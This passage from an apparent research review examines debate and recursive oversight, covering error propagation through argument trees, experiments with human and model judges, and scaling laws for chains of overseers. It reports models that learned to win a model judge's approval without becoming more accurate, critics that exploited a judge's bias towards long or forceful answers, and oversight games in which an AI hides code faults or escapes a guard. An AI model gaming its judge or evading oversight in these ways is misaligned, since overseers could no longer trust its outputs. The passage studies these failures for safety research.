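Even random errors matter when a debate catches a lie so rarely. Suppose people misjudge 1% of leaves at random. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of her debates, while an Alice who lied about the original claim might lose only 1.1%. Telling the two apart would take hundreds of thousands of debates instead of 4,700. Asking several people about each leaf would help only if they don't make the same mistakes.

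People must also be able to check easily that the aggregation rule is valid, meaning that correct answers about the subclaims guarantee a correct answer about the claim. Under one possible rule, a claim is true if most correct published papers support it. If journals rarely publish studies that find no effect, this rule can give the wrong answer even when every verdict on a paper is right. Someone has to notice this before the debate starts. The theorems don't count that effort, so they assume most of the fourth premise, that correct local verdicts combine into a correct answer.

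In return, they largely spare the judge from deciding whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. Bob calculates ρ from the rule and Alice's answers, and a program could check his arithmetic.

These theorems are about debate, but ρ also helps explain how errors build up in recursive reward modeling. If each sub-judgement has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong, and the rule that combines them has a ρ of 4, they give the verdict one level up at most a 0.04% chance of being wrong, even if their errors are correlated. After five levels, the limit is about 10%. But someone who evaluates a novel with the help of a report on its plot and prose has no fixed rule for combining the two assessments, so nobody can calculate ρ for that verdict.

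### Whether good arguments are robust

Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on uncertain human judgements at every step and would fail if one of them were wrong. Scientists already take this attitude to some extent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that someone who combines many studies will typically leave out each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

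The same condition appears in *How to Avoid Debate*, in which Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single AI system prove its answer to a judge without an opponent. They call a calculation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. For a robust calculation, the judge needs only spot checks. If the result stays the same despite errors in 1% of the answers, the judge makes on the order of a hundred checks, multiplied by factors that depend on the version of the protocol. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every calculation, because the judge must check every answer when the result depends on all of them.

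Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn isn't worth much. They suggest creating it through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. The plan can also include redundancy. If the hospital can restore its records from either of two backups, and Alice says both work, her claim that the records are recoverable is false only if she is wrong about both. In that case, ρ is 1, and Bob can check either backup. If the plan needs both backups, ρ is 2.

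However, an argument can be robust at every step and still be fragile as a whole, because the margin for error shrinks with each level. In the example with 99 papers, Alice has to be wrong about at least a quarter of the supporting papers to reverse one claim. Over five levels, she only has to be wrong about a quarter of a quarter, and so on, or roughly one in a thousand of the leaves that support her conclusion.

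Long proofs are the clearest case against treating delicacy as a warning sign. A proof with 1,000 steps is wrong if any step is wrong, so it is as sensitive as an argument can be, but mathematicians rightly trust many such proofs. Dividing the proof in half at each level doesn't help, because ρ is only 2 at each level but ten levels give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which is about one leaf per step. The prime debate has the same form, so sampling with these weights would do no better there than picking a leaf at random.

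Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that claims might divide into those that depend on exact reasoning and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. The debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This division is sensible, and it would deal with the 1,000-step proof if someone could write that proof in Lean.

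It would not deal with arguments that are both delicate and informal. The honest solutions to Barnes and Christiano's physics puzzles needed around 30 claims before they were half finished, and nobody had written those claims in a form that a computer could check. The contract is another example, because to show that it has no costly mistake, Alice has to show that every passage is sound, which is a matter of human judgement. Extra evidence about each passage may make people surer of it, but the conclusion still depends on all of them. Alice can at least fall back on doubly-efficient debate for a contract and write everything out, but if an argument has billions of leaves, she may know the right answer and have no feasible way to prove it.

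## What experiments have tested so far

The theorems assume that a person can answer single questions correctly without needing context. Only experiments can show whether real people can do this when the question comes from deep inside an argument. Most experiments on debate haven't tested this, because the judge reads a whole exchange about one answer and no rule narrows the dispute to a smaller claim. In recent work, the judge is also usually a language model.

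### People who saw one step

Ought's 2020 experiment is still the closest test. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was right or at least 90% sure was wrong. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with quotations, and a second expert picked quotations that counted against each step. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if their combined estimate was high enough at every step.

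Each of the 49 claims came in three versions: the claim alone (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and a tree with subclaims between the claim and the quotations (depth 2). The depth-2 trees had about four steps on average, and judges saw each step without the others. The procedure classified 55% of claims correctly at depth 0, 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2.

This doesn't prove that depth helps, because the researchers chose how to combine the estimates and where to set the threshold separately for each depth, after seeing the results. Other settings for the deepest trees gave 59% or 55%. Ought doesn't claim a significant difference between one level and two. Even with the best settings, the two-level procedure rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, although it approved only one of the 25 false ones.

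The mistakes are more informative than the averages, because they show that missing context caused trouble with only two levels. Under one fixed setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Another example involved the claim that a film featured high-school activists. Ebert's review called the film's characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Other remarks made this clear, including one that a character had finished college, but they were scattered through a review perhaps 5,000 characters long, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200.

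Ought hoped to go on to trees five levels deep, and eventually to claims about whole collections of books.

### Debates about a single answer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier studies of debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve people's answers to questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues reported that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had good results when only the debaters could read the text, while Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had mixed results when the debaters had no such advantage. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see.

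Recchia and colleagues also used human judges. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right. People who chatted with it got 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the main experiment, 106 people researched GPT-4's answers online, half of them with the model's advice on what to check. The advice gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple protocols and say their results have little bearing on more elaborate ones.

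### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests when a critic's objections make a judge more accurate. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, can agree or disagree with the solution and argues for its view. Neither has to defend an assigned position. A weaker model reads everything and judges the solution. The main baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

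The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers. It scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last two columns below come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and give the share in which the judge worked something out for itself.

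| Task | Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

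The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what each side had said. The successful judges scored within three points of their critics. That is useful if the critic is honest, but it also means the judge did little better than the critic it relied on.

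In their May paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say that raw judge capability does not predict the split. Their explanation had changed by June, when they rewrote their online account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and said that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. Five pairings on two kinds of task are too few to decide between these explanations, and in the May paper the researchers call their condition a hypothesis.

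Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. Longer debates are therefore not necessarily better, but the result provides little evidence about recursion, because a rebuttal here adds another speech about the same solution, while a round of recursive debate replaces the question with a smaller one.

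### What happens when models train against a judge

A judge who does well on ordinary debates may do worse once the debaters have practised on that judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this without an opposing debater. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using only a model judge's approval as the reward, and separately checked their answers against the true ones. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%.

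In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, Alice writes a solution, the judge votes on it eight times, and her reward is the share of votes in her favour. In debate, Bob writes a critique before the vote and receives the remaining share. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. A third version rewards Alice for matching the true answer, which gives a rough ceiling.

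| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. The two-point difference is small, and it comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. The results after the peak matter more. In the baseline, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth, and Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob present, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer and her accuracy held. On a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training the baseline before its accuracy fell.

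Bob also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them.

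A separate training experiment from July 2026 used Qwen3-30B debaters, an easier set of mathematics problems and a weaker Llama judge. Solutions became more accurate during training, and debate did better than a proposer with no critic. But the critic learned to condemn almost everything in forceful language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic spoke last, and the rules did not reward it for honesty. These results come from a single illustrative set of runs. They suggest that debate can improve the proposer even while the judge's verdicts get worse, which would be acceptable only if people wanted the solutions and did not rely on the verdicts.

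Kenton and colleagues also asked Alice, with no Bob, to write her solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could evaluate them in order. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge still saw every step, so this isn't a test of local judgement, but it shows that cutting an argument into easy pieces is not enough by itself.

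They also trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to tell well whether a solution was right, but when his task was to bring the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. Debate relies on judges recognising a flaw when someone points it out, and here an opponent who could tell right solutions from wrong ones often couldn't get the judge to agree.

Part of the difficulty may have been that the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number. So even after Bob pointed out a mistake, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem. In the debate about the software library, by contrast, the rules let the human stop after checking the version number.

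The third result is about systematic judge errors. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at mathematics carried over to new problems much less well, but skill at winning the judge's approval declined less. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a debater can learn a judge's errors from a small number of questions and use them everywhere.

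### More rounds without more recursion

Extra rounds helped in some of these experiments. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A rebuttal from Alice then made the verdicts more reliable and her solutions more accurate, but it made no difference with the ordinary judge.

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without training any models. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and up to 20 rebuttals of each critique. The researchers then worked out what would happen if each player submitted whichever of several attempts the judge scored highest. On programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge scored highest led to worse solutions. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped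 on logic puzzles but did harm on formal proofs.

Choosing the critic's best attempts had no measurable benefit over an ordinary critique. This fits poorly with the theory, which holds that an unchallenged claim is trustworthy because the opponent is trying to win. However, the main experiment had only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that the critic's effort may matter only on harder problems or against a proposer under more pressure to win.

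The expense of their method helps show why deep experiments are rare. One question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost roughly $500. Another round with 20 attempts per rebuttal would need about a million more calls. Arcadia Alignment say they want to study protocols that split a problem into simpler subclaims, but none of the three they tested does this.

### Chains of overseers

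*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines a different kind of depth, in which a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. This chain resembles the series of agents in recursive reward modeling, except that no human takes part and the overseers work without assistants.

They treat each step as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. Both have ratings like those of chess players. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

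$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues had many models play each other and compared the results with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, to see how skill at each game depends on general ability. They then imagined dividing the gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini into $n$ equal steps. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so its chance of success is the product of the Guards' chances of winning at each step.

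For example, suppose the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Suppose also that in one game a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, while in a second game neither role has an advantage.

| Steps in the chain | Success if the game favours the Guard | Success if it favours neither |
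|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |
| 8 | 37% | 0.1% |

Smaller steps make each game easier but add more games that could be lost. Two steps are best in the first case and one in the second. If the Guard's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches 0.0058 times the general gap, which is about 2.3 for a gap of 400.

Engels and colleagues applied the same calculation to four games. At a gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps for each game, they estimate these chances of success:

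| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after reading two opposing arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is the hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but it also has a much higher baseline, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time and a random Guard almost never wins the other games. Success generally falls as the ability gap widens, and in Debate it levels off near 50%. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of steps increases with the gap. But in Backdoor Code, extra ability helps the attacker more than the Guard, so two steps are best only for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for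 larger gaps.

Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated every figure for longer chains by assuming that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next. But a fooled Guard might train a successor with the same blind spot, or a later Guard might notice an earlier mistake. The calculation is still a useful warning that adding levels can make oversight worse, even when each level is easier than the one it replaced.

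### The same four questions

The table asks of each study how deep the recursion was, what the judge saw, who judged, and what happened.

| Study | Depth of recursion | What the judge saw | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought, 2020 | 0 to 2 levels | One step | People | 55%, 65% and 69% correct, with settings chosen afterwards |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | None | Whole debate | People | No significant gain |
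| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | None | Whole debate | People | Gain with human debaters, not with GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | None | Whole debate | Models and people | Gain when only debaters had the text |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024 | None | Whole debate | Models | Mixed |
| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | One step run, longer chains calculated | Whole game or debate | Models | 9% to 52% success at a 400-point gap |
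| Recchia and colleagues, 2026 | None | Whole answers or opposing arguments | People | No overall gain |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026 | None | Whole debate | Models | Gain in three of five pairings |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | None | Whole debate | Models | Extra rounds often helped, a better critic did not |
| Zhou, 2026 | None | One answer | Model | Approval rose to 94%, accuracy stayed at 20% |
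| Separate training experiment, July 2026 | None | Whole debate | Models | Better solutions, worse verdicts |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | None | Whole debate | Model | Accuracy up two points, verdicts stayed informative |

Only Ought's experiment combined human judges, isolated steps and a measurement of the top-level answer, and it stopped at two levels. Other work with people went deeper but changed one of these conditions. Barnes and colleagues' judges could look back at earlier rounds, Wen and colleagues' judges saw every layer, and the labellers in the book-summary project had to assume the summaries they worked from were accurate.

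No study published since 2025 seems to have had people judge isolated steps of a recursion more than two levels deep, though one may exist that is hard to find. In an old experiment on models, EleutherAI gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems. When the model worked in several steps, it got 66% right at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. When it answered directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2%. Working in steps helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell with depth because one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong. GPT-3 is far behind current models, and arithmetic needs no context, so the result is weak evidence about how people judge arguments.

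### An experiment that would separate the two views

A direct test would keep the leaves equally difficult while varying their depth and how much of the tree the judge sees. Experts could write claim trees one, three and five levels deep about practical questions with known answers, such as whether a past project finished on time. A separate group would first judge each leaf as a standalone statement, and the researchers would keep only the leaves that about 90% of this group got right.

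New judges would then see the leaf alone, the path from the original claim down to it, or the whole tree. With two subclaims under each claim, a tree has 3, 15 or 63 claims at the three depths, while a path has 2, 4 or 6. People who know the full argument would decide the right verdict on each leaf, given everything the argument assumes. The experimenters would also have to add irrelevant text to the shorter materials for some judges. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a fall in accuracy came from nesting or from having more to read.

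| What the judge sees | If one-step judging escapes the limit | If the nesting comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf alone | About 90% right at every depth | Accuracy falls as more assumptions go missing |
| Path | About 90% right at every depth | Accuracy falls as the judge has more conditions to combine |
| Whole tree | Accuracy falls, or judges take much longer | Accuracy falls, or judges take much longer |

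Accuracy could well fall for judges who see the leaf alone but not for those who see the path. That would mean people need the context but can handle it, so a protocol could work by passing it down. If accuracy fell for both groups, a designer would have to find a shorter way to describe the context.

The experts who write the trees shouldn't know what the experiment is about. If the researchers decided how often an assumption higher up reverses the verdict on a leaf, they would largely be deciding the result for judges who see only the leaf. Some leaves should also need no context, like "75 is prime". These would act as a control, because a judge who sees only such a leaf reads the same words however deep it is in the tree.

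The experiment is not especially large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, it needs about 200 independent judgements per condition, or 1,800 across nine conditions. Ought collected 2,722. In practice the experiment would need more than 1,800, since two judgements by the same person, or on the same leaf, are not independent.

In a second stage, trained debaters could choose which leaf the judge sees, and researchers could compare the verdicts with those on randomly chosen leaves. The difference would show how much a dishonest debater gains by choosing the leaf. The researchers should also record whether the top-level answer was right.

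Recursive reward modeling needs its own version of the experiment, in which people judge the same final task with help from the last assistant in a trained series of one, three or five. The human would see much the same thing each time, and only the length of the series would change. Researchers could also deliberately teach the first assistant a mistake and trace it through the series to see at which level, if any, a human judge corrected it.
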